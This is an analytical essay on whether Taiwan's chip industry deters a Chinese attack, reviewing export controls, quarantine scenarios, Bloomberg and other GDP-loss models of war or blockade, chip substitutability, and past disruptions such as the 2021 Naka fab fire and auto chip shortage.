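How far Thompson's argument holds in late 2026 depends partly on the export controls, which restrict China's supply of finished chips, foundry services and chipmaking tools. For finished chips, licensing of Nvidia's H200 has been easier since January 2026, which is the direction Thompson wanted. For foundry services, Taiwan has added its own rules. Since June 2025 its exporters have needed a licence to sell to listed Chinese companies, even through third parties, according to The Diplomat's *Silicon Statecraft Alignment* (2025). China could not buy extreme ultraviolet chipmaking tools even before Washington tightened its controls in October 2022. Taiwan's obligations were still unclear in October 2026, when Yee asked in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle* (2026)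 what "alignment" with American controls requires under the two sides' trade agreement.

Chinese production is growing. SMIC earned a record $3.19 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8 percent of it from China, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. The newspaper, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, quotes an analyst who thinks the gap with the world's best chipmakers is no longer wide. It also reports that a Shanghai company's lithography machines have processed more than 10 million wafers for Chinese chipmakers. Those are "dry" machines, which use a much older technology than extreme ultraviolet lithography.

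The sales figures are weaker evidence that China is catching up. China's three largest foundries held a combined 8.5 percent of the world market in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7 percent in 2022, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準*. They have built a lot of capacity for mature chips, but most of the new spending has gone to advanced ones. Their falling share therefore does not mean they make fewer chips than before.

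TSMC's accounts show no recent retreat by Chinese customers. Their share of its revenue was 9 percent in the last quarter of 2025, the same as a year earlier, even though TSMC shipped almost 16 percent more wafers. Observer gives TSMC's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $46.7 billion. If 9 percent of this still came from China, Chinese customers spent about $4.2 billion at TSMC, compared with $2.9 billion at SMIC, China's largest foundry. The two amounts would be equal if the share had fallen to 6.2 percent. TSMC's chips cost more, so the gap in the number of chips would be smaller or might even be reversed.

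Thompson's argument fits Huawei best. Bloomberg's analysts think Huawei's supply chain would partly protect it from the loss of Taiwan, while Xiaomi, Vivo, Oppo and Honor would suffer. TSMC's plants in mainland China could not make up the loss, because TSMC keeps them several generations behind, as the Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan’s Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* (2025) describes.

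Even Huawei is not fully independent, because SMIC makes its AI chips with a 7-nanometre process that, Thompson wrote, runs almost entirely on Western equipment. Foreign governments could respond to a war by cutting off parts and service for those machines. This would be retaliation, so it would add to R, the cost that an attacker might hope to avoid. Huawei is therefore more exposed to sanctions than to losing Taiwan's chips.

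China's stake in TSMC's output has shrunk most in AI, where American export controls have the most effect, and much less in consumer electronics. A leadership that cared mainly about AI and weapons might tolerate the phone makers' losses. But those losses would reach factories and workers across the country, which weakens the claim that China could now destroy TSMC with little harm to itself.

Thompson's remedy was to let Chinese companies, including Huawei, order chips from TSMC and buy Nvidia's best processors, while closing the loopholes in the ban on chipmaking tools. China would then depend on Taiwan again. He accepted that this would speed up Chinese AI. Defense Priorities also points out that if the prospect of losing chips could deter China from attacking, China would probably wait until it was self-sufficient, so dependence may only postpone a war.

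### American fabs and the reason to defend Taiwan

The United States is trying to reduce its exposure. TSMC's first Arizona fab is producing chips, and its second is complete and should reach high-volume production in the third quarter of 2027. The third could contribute from 2028 at the earliest, according to the Taiwanese financial journalist 周 in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. In Texas, TSMC has sent teams to look at possible sites, and Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two factories. Elon Musk wants Terafab to start volume production in the second half of 2028 but admits the schedule is very uncertain.

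These plants will not replace Taiwan's soon. Taiwan's Institute for Information Industry reports in UDN's *台灣半導體核心難動搖 資策會：2030年產能占比仍逼近八成* that Taiwanese chipmakers have 83 percent of their capacity in Taiwan and 1 percent in the United States. It expects those shares to be 79 percent and 3 percent by 2030. But the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, aims to move about 40 percent of Taiwan's chipmaking to the United States. Jacobs writes in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that the projects under way would raise American capacity by roughly half by 2030, but that the country would still account for only about 10 percent of world output.

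A fab in Arizona can also depend on Taiwan. TSMC had to send the first wafer of Nvidia AI chips it made there to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which turns the wafer into finished processors. TSMC's research and development is in Taiwan too. If the island were cut off, the Arizona plants could keep making wafers but might be unable to finish some of the chips that AI companies most need.

The new plants have little effect on self-deterrence in the strict sense, because Xiaomi's loss would be the same whether or not Apple had another supplier in Arizona. They do more to weaken the version of the silicon shield in which the United States fights to protect its chip supply, since it would lose less and have less reason to fight. But the plants also lower D, so an attacker would gain less by destroying Taiwan's fabs to hold back American AI.

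Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that TSMC's ten planned plants in the United States could have the opposite effect on Washington, giving it such a large economic interest in Taiwan that it is drawn into a war over the island. He argues that protecting fabs cannot justify fighting a nuclear power. His fear is plausible while the Arizona plants depend on Taiwanese packaging and research. It would be less plausible if they could run independently, since Washington would then have its own supply.

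### Control without capture

Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, argues in an interview with Chandran (2026), *TSMC fuels the global economy and China knows it*, that China might be able to gain control of Taiwan's chip exports without touching the fabs. In a quarantine, which might begin with the announcement of a new customs authority, Beijing could let chips leave for some customers and delay them for others.

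Analysts cited in Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning* (2026) think China could use inspections, drills and restricted zones to create enough uncertainty to drive away insurers and shipping companies, without having to stop every ship. The precedent is the 2026 disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, where a few strikes and harassed vessels were enough to raise insurance costs and make ships change course, according to Hanacek and Richards in *Asymmetric Spending*.

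In 2023, Collins and Erickson imagined one such case, set in August 2027. In their scenario, China requires aircraft bound for Taiwan to land first at Chinese airports and ships to stop for inspection. Xi Jinping assures the chipmakers' suppliers and customers that their shipments are safe. Food and fuel run low in Taiwan, TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, and a Chinese state fund and SMIC offer to buy 51 percent of the company. Beijing says it will protect all traffic to the island if TSMC and Taiwan's government accept.

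This scenario undermines the argument that captured fabs would be useless, which assumes that foreign suppliers would refuse to serve them. Suppliers probably would refuse after an invasion, but Collins and Erickson think ASML and the others might keep serving TSMC after a forced sale that Washington had done nothing to prevent. They also think American customers might oppose any embargo because their businesses needed the chips. Collins and Erickson consider such a takeover improbable but very dangerous. Freymann likewise warned in The Wire China's *Eyck Freymann on Defending Taiwan* (2026) that China would probably take the lead in AI if it gained control of the fabs intact.

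An administrative quarantine appeals to Beijing because both L and R could be small. Chips would keep reaching Chinese factories, and other governments would find it harder to justify a military response. Lowy Institute's *How Beijing could throttle Taiwan without firing a shot* distinguishes this kind of quarantine from an armed naval blockade, which counts as an act of war.

In the invented example, suppose a quarantine has a 30% chance of achieving the aim worth 140, so B is 42. Subtracting an L of 5 and an R of 10 makes the quarantine worth 27. An invasion that cut off chips for two years was worth 25, so the attacker invaded when S, the value of not invading, was 15. With a quarantine available, S rises to at least 27 and the attacker no longer invades. The fabs survive, even though the loss of chips from an invasion has not changed.

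American intelligence agencies reported in 2026 that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan and have no fixed timetable for unification. Freymann sees this as consistent with his view that Beijing would prefer to take the island without a fight. The finding is equally consistent with fear of an American intervention, so it is weak evidence that concern about chips restrains Beijing.

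A quarantine might also be hard to control. It would have to frighten enough shippers to put pressure on Taiwan without frightening away the ones that carry chips to China. Hanacek and Richards point out that Chinese military writings on a "joint blockade campaign" describe a far more violent operation, which may open with large-scale missile strikes on ports and infrastructure. In December 2025 China's forces practised blockading Taiwan's main ports. If a quarantine turned into such a campaign, Chinese factories would lose their Taiwanese chips too.

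## Economic models of losing Taiwan's chips

Trade figures show who buys Taiwan's chips, but not how much output an economy would lose without them. Economists and consultants usually express that loss as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Most have modelled a war or a blockade, which would disrupt trade and financial markets as well as the chip supply. Their headline figures therefore include much more than the loss of the fabs, and only part of each figure is evidence for self-deterrence.

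### How Bloomberg's model works

Bloomberg Economics published the most detailed of these models in February 2026. Its analysts described five possible futures for Taiwan, from war to reconciliation, and estimated how each would affect GDP through chips, trade and financial markets.

They started from Taiwan's share of chipmaking capacity, 62 percent for leading-edge logic chips and 31 percent for less advanced ones. They then identified the industries that use chips directly: computers and electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, motor vehicles, and other transport equipment such as aircraft. These industries account for 5.3 percent of the world's value added, or almost $6 trillion a year. An industry's value added is the value of its output minus what it pays other industries for parts and materials, and the total across all industries in an economy is roughly its GDP.

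The results depend heavily on how far output falls when chips run short. Supply-chain experts call a part a "golden screw" if production stops without it. The analysts treated chips this way, so they assumed that a factory that gets 60 percent fewer chips makes 60 percent fewer phones. In the blockade scenario, output falls by 60 percent for advanced electronics such as smartphones and by 30 percent for goods that use older chips, such as cars and home electronics.

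The war scenario has larger shortages. China stops exporting chips, while export controls, shipping problems and a lack of Taiwanese materials and packaging hold back chipmakers elsewhere. Outside China, output falls by 75 percent for advanced electronics and by 65 percent for the other chip-using industries. China keeps its chips for its own factories, which face a shortfall of 30 percent.

The analysts traced the damage to the rest of the economy using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. For example, carmakers that build fewer cars buy less metal, so metal producers cut back too.

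The analysts modeled the damage to trade separately. In the war scenario, the United States and China stop trading, and China and America's allies put tariffs of 50 percent on each other's goods. In the blockade scenario, the tariffs are 50 percent between the United States and China and 25 percent between China and the allies. The tariffs represent every kind of economic pressure, including financial sanctions and export bans. The war also reduces the capacity of ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia. The analysts used an existing model of how the world's trade passes through 1,380 ports to estimate which goods would be held up.

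Many industries would lose both chips and foreign customers. For each industry, the analysts counted only the larger of the two losses to avoid counting the same output twice. For example, an industry that would lose 40 percent of its output for lack of chips and 30 percent for lack of customers loses 40 percent in the model, not 70.

Finally, the analysts added a shock to the VIX, an index of how sharply investors expect American share prices to swing. They assumed a shock of five standard deviations in the war scenario, about as large as the jump after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and two in the blockade scenario. They then estimated the lost GDP using a statistical model of how financial shocks spread between economies.

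### What war and blockade would cost

Bloomberg's analysts estimate that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, a bigger economic shock than either the Covid-19 pandemic or the financial crisis of 2007–09. They also modeled a blockade of Taiwan, but published those results for only three economies and the world as a whole.

| Economy | Change in GDP in the first year of a war | Change in GDP in the first year of a blockade |
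|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| Taiwan | −40% (an assumption) | −12.5% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |
| South Korea | −23% | |
| Japan | −14.7% | |
| European Union | −10.9% | |
| India | −8% | |
| United Kingdom | −6.1% | |

The analysts based Taiwan's 40 percent loss in the war on the losses other economies have suffered in modern wars, rather than calculating it with the model. For simplicity, they also assumed that the war and the blockade would each last a full year, although they think a war could plausibly last a few months and expect a blockade to end much sooner than a year. They assumed that the war stays within the Asia-Pacific, that neither great power strikes the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons.

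China would lose a larger share of its GDP than the United States in both scenarios. The American economy is about one and a half times as large, so in dollars the two countries would lose roughly the same amount in the war, while China would lose nearly twice as much in the blockade. These figures support the first two conditions for self-deterrence, that the shock is large and that the attacker bears a large share of it. To justify a blockade only to weaken the United States, China would have to care almost twice as much about each dollar the United States lost as about each dollar of its own losses.

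In a milder scenario, where tensions rise but trade with Taiwan largely continues, China loses only 0.6 percent of GDP. A blockade increases that loss by 8.3 percentage points, and a war adds only 2.1 more. Most of China's loss thus occurs once Taiwan's chips stop arriving. A complete, year-long blockade would therefore spare Beijing little of the economic loss from a war, whereas a quarantine that let the chips through might spare it much more.

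China's 11 percent loss includes the effects of retaliation, namely lost trade with the United States and the allies' tariffs, so only part of it is evidence for self-deterrence. Bloomberg has not published a split of China's loss by channel. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* splits South Korea's loss into 15.5 percentage points for semiconductors, 6 for trade and 1.5 for finance. The newspaper describes these as losses by industry, but they add up to 23, so they are almost certainly the model's three channels.

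Chips thus make up two-thirds of South Korea's loss. The proportion for China in a war is probably lower, since its factories face a 30 percent shortfall while South Korea's face 65 to 75 percent. The blockade is a better guide to China's loss from chips, because the analysts attribute the damage there largely to missing chips and less to trade tensions. If "largely" means more than half, a year without Taiwan's chips would cost China between about 4.5 and 8.9 percent of its GDP. This is the closest the published results come to L, the attacker's own loss in the rule for deciding whether to attack.

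Any such figure calls for caution, because modelling choices that hardly affect the estimate of the world's loss can greatly change the estimate of the attacker's. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics put the world's loss from a war at 10.2 percent, close to the 9.6 percent in its 2026 version. But it put China's loss at 16.7 percent, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, about one and a half times the 2026 figure. China's exposure had not fallen that much in two years, but the analysts had replaced their trade model, updated the underlying data from 2018 to 2022 and changed how they treated China's chip plants. The older version counted those plants' output among the chips lost in a war, while the newer one assumes China keeps it for itself.

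### Estimates from industry, government and think tanks

In late 2021, American officials gave chip executives a classified briefing on the danger to Taiwan. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* recounts that the executives were skeptical, partly because they thought an attack would damage China's own economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told them that countries would evidently seize territory even when it hurt their economies. The Semiconductor Industry Association then hired McKinsey to study what would happen if companies could get no chips from Taiwan.

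McKinsey's 2022 report estimated that the United States would lose 11 percent of its output, or $2.5 trillion, and China 16 percent, or $2.8 trillion. Both percentages are higher than Bloomberg's 2026 figures for an entire war, although McKinsey considered only the loss of chips. The report is confidential, so outsiders cannot check its method. McKinsey credited Taiwan with enabling about $10 trillion of the world's GDP, far more than the $6 trillion of value added in the industries that use chips directly, so it probably counted a wider range of businesses that rely on electronic devices. The association's members stood to gain from the chip subsidies that Washington was then preparing, so they had an interest in a large estimate.

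A year earlier, the association had published a much smaller estimate, that a complete one-year stop would cost electronics makers up to $500 billion in revenue and Taiwanese chipmakers $42 billion, according to the Taipei Times. An official American estimate is closer to this figure. In May 2023 Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, told senators that if an invasion stopped TSMC's production, the worldwide impact would be $600 billion to $1 trillion a year "for the first few years", Reuters reported. Haines called this a general estimate. It is at most about 1 percent of world GDP a year.

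*The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2022, estimates that a blockade stopping all of Taiwan's trade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk each year. Companies that need Taiwanese chips could lose $1.6 trillion in revenue, assuming each industry's sales fall in proportion to the share of its chips that comes from TSMC. Another $565 billion is other trade with Taiwan, and $270 billion is trade between China and the rest of the world that would stall because banks became unwilling to finance it.

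Rhodium's researchers warned that their total was not an estimate of lost GDP. A phone maker's revenue includes what it pays its suppliers, so adding up the revenue of several companies can count the same part more than once. But they left out sanctions, fighting and knock-on effects, and regarded the total as a minimum. Knock-on effects could reach countries that buy few chips. The Duke Center for International Development, for example, expects a quarantine or blockade to cause turmoil in exporters of raw materials such as Chile and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

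A figure from Rhodium's research had already circulated without this warning. A month earlier, investingLive's *US says conflict & a Chinese blockade of Taiwan trade would spark* (2022) reported that the US State Department had shared the research with allied governments, and gave the estimate as $2.5 trillion in "economic losses". The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, estimates $2.7 trillion for a blockade and $10 trillion for a full war, according to its website Vision of Humanity.

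*If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report for the German Marshall Fund, focuses on China's losses. Logan Wright and Charlie Vest wrote the chapter on the economy. Vest also co-wrote Rhodium's 2022 study, so the chapter and that study are not independent. The chapter covers a quarantine of several weeks that American escorts break, and an invasion that fails after months of fighting with the United States. Wright and Vest give no new GDP estimate because they think it more useful to ask how the losses would affect Beijing's decisions.

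They point out that exports make up 20 percent of China's GDP and support about 13 percent of its jobs. Demand at home has been weak since the property market collapsed, so China relies more on foreign customers than it did five years earlier. They argue that in a limited conflict this dependence would push Beijing to back down before the losses mounted, but they do not expect it to prevent a major war.

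However, Wright and Vest's view of a major war rests partly on the assumption that Beijing would begin one only if it was so committed that the economic consequences had become secondary. Economic losses cannot, by definition, deter a government that committed. The chapter does not settle whether losses on this scale would keep Beijing from becoming so committed in the first place.

| Source | Date | Scenario | What it measures | Result |
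|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association, in the Taipei Times | 2021 | One year without Taiwan's chips | Revenue of electronics makers | Up to −$500 billion |
| McKinsey, in Mickle | 2022 | No chips from Taiwan | National output | United States −11%, China −16% |
| Rhodium Group | 2022 | Blockade without fighting or sanctions | Activity at risk per year | Over $2 trillion |
| Haines, in Reuters | 2023 | Invasion stops TSMC's production | Worldwide impact per year | $600 billion to $1 trillion |
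| Greitens and colleagues | 2025 | Short quarantine; failed invasion | How China's losses would arise | No new GDP figure |
| Bloomberg Economics | 2026 | One-year blockade | First-year GDP | World −5.3%, China −8.9% |
| Bloomberg Economics | 2026 | One-year war | First-year GDP | World −9.6%, China −11% |

### The loss from chips alone

None of the public models covers a case in which the fabs are ruined but other trade continues as before. A rough calculation from Bloomberg's inputs illustrates the possible size of the loss in that case, but it is not a forecast.

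The industries that use chips directly produce 5.3 percent of the world's value added. If their output fell by 30 percent, the direct loss would be about 1.6 percent of world GDP; if it fell by 60 percent, the loss would be about 3.2 percent. With world GDP at about $110 trillion, the level Bloomberg's figures imply, that is $1.8 trillion to $3.5 trillion a year. Where the loss falls in this range depends on how much of the value added comes from advanced electronics, whose output would fall by 60 percent, and how much from cars and other goods, whose output would fall by 30 percent. If the split were even, which is a guess, output would fall by 45 percent on average and the loss would be 2.4 percent of world GDP, or $2.6 trillion.

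In *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks, and the Impact of Globalization*, Elliott and Jackson (2025) value the finished goods that contain chips at about $5 trillion. In their simplest case, losing a given percentage of chips stops production of the same percentage of those goods. A loss of 30 to 60 percent would therefore cost $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion, close to the range above even though the starting figure is different.

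Spillovers to other industries would raise the total. Bloomberg estimates that a blockade of Taiwan would cost the world 5.3 percent of GDP. Losing the chips alone cannot cost more than the whole blockade, and if it accounts for more than half of the blockade's cost, it costs at least 2.7 percent. A year without Taiwan's chips would therefore cost the world roughly 3 to 5 percent of GDP, provided that output falls in line with chip supply.

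Little of this loss would come from blocked shipping lanes. Veetil and Vemmarath (2026), in *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions*, modelled a long, simultaneous closure of the Strait of Malacca, the Korea Strait and the waters around Taiwan, and found that it would cost the world about 0.4 percent of GDP. Most ships could take another route. They assumed that Taiwan's chip exports would continue because chips leave the island by air. Their estimate excludes finished goods and damage to ports, so it understates the losses from disrupted shipping in a war. But it suggests that most of the damage from a blockade of Taiwan would come from the loss of chip exports.

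During a war, sparing the fabs would prevent less economic damage than is attributed to the loss of chips. If an industry loses 40 percent of its output for lack of chips, but would still lose 30 percent for lack of foreign customers if it had all the chips it needed, sparing the fabs would save only 10 percent of its output. In Bloomberg's war scenario, China's exporters lose all their American customers and face steep tariffs in Europe and Japan, so a working fab in Taiwan would make little difference to some of them.

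### How replaceable the chips are

The estimates above would be too high if manufacturers could find other chips or use fewer. Elliott and Jackson explain why this depends on how much time has passed. Suppose a car needs a chip that costs a few cents and comes from a single plant. When the plant closes, the carmaker cannot finish the car, so the economy loses the whole car. Once another plant starts to make the chip at a higher cost, the loss shrinks to the extra cost of the chip.

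They estimate that a 5 percent shortage of chips would cost about $250 billion in the short run, because it would stop production of 5 percent of the $5 trillion of goods that contain chips. In the long run, a 5 percent fall in the chip industry's productivity would cost only about $25 billion, or 5 percent of the $500 billion that buyers spend on chips. So Bloomberg's assumption is close to the short-run extreme.

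This extreme is realistic when every producer of a good needs the same part and every supplier of that part is disrupted. It is too pessimistic if some producers have other suppliers or use a different design. The iPhone fits the extreme well because it depends on processes that only TSMC's Taiwanese plants offer, while a washing machine with a common controller chip does not fit it.

Even before new fabs open, prices can reduce the damage by directing the remaining chips to the most valuable products. AI companies can probably pay more per chip than phone makers, so they might take much of the leading-edge capacity left outside Taiwan once they had adapted their designs to another manufacturer's process. A strike that removed 62 percent of total leading-edge capacity might then slow a rival's AI by less than 62 percent and hurt ordinary consumers more. However, adapting a design takes time,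 and TSMC's packaging plants in Taiwan would also be gone.

Other countries could not quickly produce many more chips. Economists at the US International Trade Commission estimated in 2023 that a major disruption of trade with Taiwan would raise the price of logic chips for American manufacturers by 59 percent. They thought American chipmakers could increase production by 5 percent at most, as ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, reports. The price estimate describes buyers who can still get chips if they pay enough, which many could not do in the first months. The harm could therefore be greater than the price rise suggests, even for products such as cars, where chips are a small part of the cost.

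The loss could also be greater than Bloomberg's main estimate. If the shortage were spread so widely that every factory lacked at least one essential part, all industries that use chips might stop. Bloomberg's analysts calculated that the first-year cost of a war would then exceed 15 percent of world GDP.

### China's own chips

In Bloomberg's war scenario, China stops exporting chips, which greatly increases other countries' losses. Outside China, output of cars and other goods that use older chips falls by 65 percent, compared with 30 percent in the blockade scenario, where Chinese chips are still on sale. Stopping exports lets Beijing increase its rivals' losses while protecting its own factories, so in the terms of the rule, D rises and L falls. Each new mature-chip plant in China strengthens this effect if it can keep running without foreign parts and servicing.

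The 30 percent shortfall may be too low for some Chinese factories. Phone makers such as Xiaomi need processors that China's mature-chip plants cannot make. If 30 percent is an average for all Chinese manufacturing, the phone makers' loss must be well above it. If the analysts instead applied 30 percent to every industry, the model understates China's loss. It is unclear from their published description of the method which they did.

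### A fall in AI investment

Bloomberg's model uses input-output data from 2022, before most of the boom in AI data centres. The analysts also counted only manufacturing industries as direct chip users. A company that rents out computing power can keep using the processors it owns, but without new ones it has to stop expanding. Builders, electricians and suppliers of cooling equipment would then lose work as well.

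Financial markets could make this worse. In January 2024 TSMC's 20 largest customers had a combined market value of about $7.4 trillion, and by February 2026 the ten largest alone were worth $14 trillion. A fall in share prices reduces GDP indirectly, when shareholders spend less and companies cancel investments. The analysts warned that a crisis might cause a larger financial shock than the one in their model, which could add to America's loss of 6.6 percent. They also left out China's likely bans on exports of critical minerals and magnets.

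These omissions mostly concern the United States, so they raise D more than L. A government that wants to slow American AI might even attack in order to cause a collapse in AI investment. But China would also be hurt, because a deep American recession would reduce demand for Chinese exports everywhere.

### How soon the losses would arrive

An attacker's leaders may give less weight to losses that come late. The first losses would come from investors selling. *Scared Strait*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), predicts that in the short term the market reaction to a war, or to the belief that one was imminent, would far exceed the effect of financial sanctions. It expects damage to factories and trade to emerge more slowly unless there is a blockade or combat. No government has to order investors to sell, so China would suffer the market losses even if other countries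 failed to agree on sanctions. Those losses therefore count toward self-deterrence, even though they have little to do with chips.

Wright and Vest expect the losses to rise suddenly. Investors tend to discount the chance of a full-scale war because it would be ruinous for China, and may stay calm through several rounds of escalation. Once war looked inevitable, they would rush to take their money out of China, the currency would fall, and the central bank would have to spend its reserves to support it. Leaders watching the markets for warnings might see none until they could no longer back down without humiliation.

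Stocks of chips would delay the shortage. Bloomberg's analysts expect inventories to run out within weeks, and Wright and Vest think they could last several weeks. McKinsey found that many of the largest American technology companies could operate for several months. These estimates may be compatible, because a stock lasts longer when some chips keep arriving. A company with enough chips for one month of normal production can cover a 60 percent shortfall for about seven weeks, and a 30 percent shortfall for more than three months.

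If every manufacturer held a month's supply of the right chips, the first-year shortfall would drop from 60 to 52 percent for advanced electronics and from 30 to 22 percent for other goods. The direct loss in the illustration would fall from 2.4 to 1.9 percent of world GDP. Stocks help only once, so they make little difference to a loss that lasts for years. But a government planning an attack can tell its companies to stock up beforehand, while its rivals may have no warning.

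According to Wright and Vest, the stocks could last longer than Taiwan could hold out against a blockade without foreign help. Taiwan reportedly keeps less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which provides almost half of its electricity. If Chinese leaders expect Taiwan to give in within a month, they may also expect the fabs to restart before the chip shortage hurts Chinese factories. They would then see a forecast based on a year without chips as irrelevant. They could still be wrong about how long Taiwan would hold out, or about whether foreign suppliers would be willing to serve the fabs afterwards.

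### After the first year

Bloomberg's figures cover only the first year, so they fit a blockade better than the destruction of the fabs. The analysts expect that intact fabs could start to recover once a blockade ended, although restarting exports might take months if the plants had stood idle. Destroyed fabs would take years to replace.

Extending the illustration shows how much more destroying the fabs would cost than blockading them. Suppose that a year without Taiwan's chips directly costs the world 2.4 percent of its GDP, ignoring stocks and spillovers. A one-year blockade followed by three months of restarting would cost 3 percent of a year's GDP. Suppose instead that the fabs are destroyed, and that new plants and better substitutes reduce the annual loss by equal steps until it disappears after five years. The annual losses would be 2.4, 1.9, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.5 percent, or 7.2 percent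 in total. That is about $8 trillion, $4.6 trillion more than the blockade would cost.

The pace of recovery in this example is invented, and the actual recovery could be faster. Elliott and Jackson cite one study which found that companies could hardly replace missing inputs within a quarter, and another, of the 2011 earthquake in Japan, which found that they partly replaced them within a year. Leading-edge chips are harder to replace than most of the inputs in those studies. Haines's estimate of an annual loss of up to $1 trillion for "the first few years" also implies that the damage would last well beyond the first year.

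These later losses matter most when an attacker is deciding whether to strike the fabs during a war, because it could still avoid them by leaving the plants intact. None of the published models estimates these losses for China.

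## Past chip shortages and market shocks

The models' results depend on how fast output recovers and how easily buyers find other chips. Earthquakes, a factory fire and the worldwide shortage of 2020–2022 provide partial evidence on both. Share prices during past crises in the Taiwan Strait give some idea of how investors would react.

### Earthquakes in Taiwan

In September 1999 an earthquake cut off TSMC's electricity and badly disrupted its production. *On the nature of the stock market* notes that TSMC's share price hardly moved, while the shares of its South Korean competitors rose sharply because investors expected demand for their chips to increase. South Korean companies would find it much harder to replace TSMC's lost output today, when Samsung's foundry revenue is less than a tenth of TSMC's.

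The magnitude-7.2 earthquake of April 3, 2024 did little harm to TSMC's fabs. They kept their power, and more than 70 percent of their equipment was working again within ten hours, as Chen and Lin reported for the trade newspaper Digitimes. All the fabs were back to normal within three days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024). TSMC lost some unfinished wafers but expected to make up most of the production. Its revenue that quarter rose 13.6 percent from the quarter before, TSMC (2024) announced, and the earthquake loss of NT$3 billion after insurance was about 0.4 percent of that revenue.

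The January 2025 earthquake was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but cost TSMC more. The company again had to scrap wafers but found no structural damage (TSMC, 2025).

A stoppage of a few days thus barely affects the companies that buy the chips, because the fabs can catch up. This fits the view that the length of a stoppage matters far more than the stoppage itself. TSMC's recovery in 2024 is a weak guide to the effects of a war, though, because the company expects earthquakes and prepares for them, and its staff, suppliers and insurers were all there to help.

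### The fire at Naka

On March 19, 2021, a fire broke out at a fab in Naka, Japan, owned by Renesas, a large supplier of chips to carmakers. The fire burned a small part of one building, but Renesas had to stop production throughout the building. Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021) put the financial impact at about 17 billion yen for each month without production.

Renesas restarted the building after 29 days, at just under a tenth of its former capacity (*UPDATE 6*, 2021). It hoped to return to full capacity by the end of May. A later notice from Renesas (2021) put capacity on that date at 88 percent, and Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) announced full recovery in late June.

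| Date in 2021 | Capacity compared with before the fire |
|---|---|
| March 19 | 0% |
| April 17 | Just under 10% |
| End of May | 88% |
| June 24 | 100% |

If capacity rose steadily between these dates, the building lost about 53 days of output over 97 days. Because a wafer takes weeks to pass through a fab, Renesas expected shipments to return to normal later than production, in the third week of July, four months after the fire.

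Other plants replaced part of the loss. Other Renesas fabs or foundries could also make about two-thirds of the building's products. At first these plants were too busy to take on all the work because chip demand was high. By April, however, Renesas expected them to make 98 percent of two months' output of those products. The remaining third of the products had no substitute, so buyers depended on whatever stocks they had.

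Substitution on this scale would be harder after a loss of Taiwan's fabs, because the world's largest foundry would be among those shut down. Renesas could also get new equipment quickly. A month after the fire, it had arranged to replace 17 of the 23 damaged machines by the end of April. A company that had lost several leading-edge fabs would need far more machines, and their makers might refuse to send them to a war zone or an occupied island.

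### The shortage of 2020–2022

The Naka fire made an existing shortage worse. Carmakers had cut their chip orders early in the pandemic, and by the time car sales recovered, makers of computers and other electronics had taken much of the fabs' capacity. The consulting firm AlixPartners forecast in January 2021 that carmakers would lose $61 billion in revenue that year. In May AlixPartners (2021) raised the forecast to $110 billion, with lost production of 3.9 million vehicles.

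The best-known estimate of the chip shortage's cost to the auto industry, $210 billion, comes from AlixPartners' press release *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (September 23, 2021), which also put the number of vehicles lost at 7.7 million. Both figures were forecasts made with three months of the year left, so it is a mistake to quote $210 billion as the final cost. Carmakers were also short of resin, steel and workers, so it is hard to tell how many of the lost vehicles they would have built with enough chips. Some buyers presumably waited and bought a car later.

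The forecast works out at about $27,000 per missing vehicle, roughly the price of a whole car. This fits Elliott and Jackson's argument that, in the short run, an economy that lacks a cheap part loses the entire product. Stocks were too small to prevent this. Dan Hearsch of AlixPartners said there were "no 'shock absorbers' left in the industry" for production or materials.

Even so, the $210 billion in lost revenue was only about 0.2 percent of world GDP, and the true share was smaller because carmakers' revenue includes what they pay for parts. Bloomberg's estimate for a year-long blockade of Taiwan is more than 25 times as large. Almost every fab in the world was still working during the shortage, and no government was trying to keep chips from carmakers. The shortage supports the claim that a small gap in supply can badly damage one industry, but economists cannot just multiply its losses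 to estimate the cost of losing Taiwan.

AlixPartners' forecast more than tripled in eight months. If specialists underestimated a shortage while it was happening, a government's advisers could easily underestimate a much larger one in advance. Leaders who already want to attack may also prefer the lowest forecast.

### Share prices in Taiwan Strait crises

*Hurting without Hitting* (He, Nielsson and Wang, 2015) is the fullest study of how investors react to tension over Taiwan. It examines share prices around major political events since 1995 that damaged relations between Taiwan and China without leading to violence. Taiwanese shares fell by an average of 4 percent over the day of the announcement and the next trading day, and the effect lasted. Chinese shares also fell, but by less.

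He and his co-authors found that companies located near possible combat zones lost more than others, which suggests that investors feared a war. But companies with ties to Taiwan's pro-independence camp also lost more, especially if they exported to the mainland or had invested there. Companies that sold well-known consumer brands on the mainland did no worse than others, so Chinese shoppers were probably not boycotting Taiwanese goods. The researchers concluded that the Chinese government was pressuring its political opponents' businesses.

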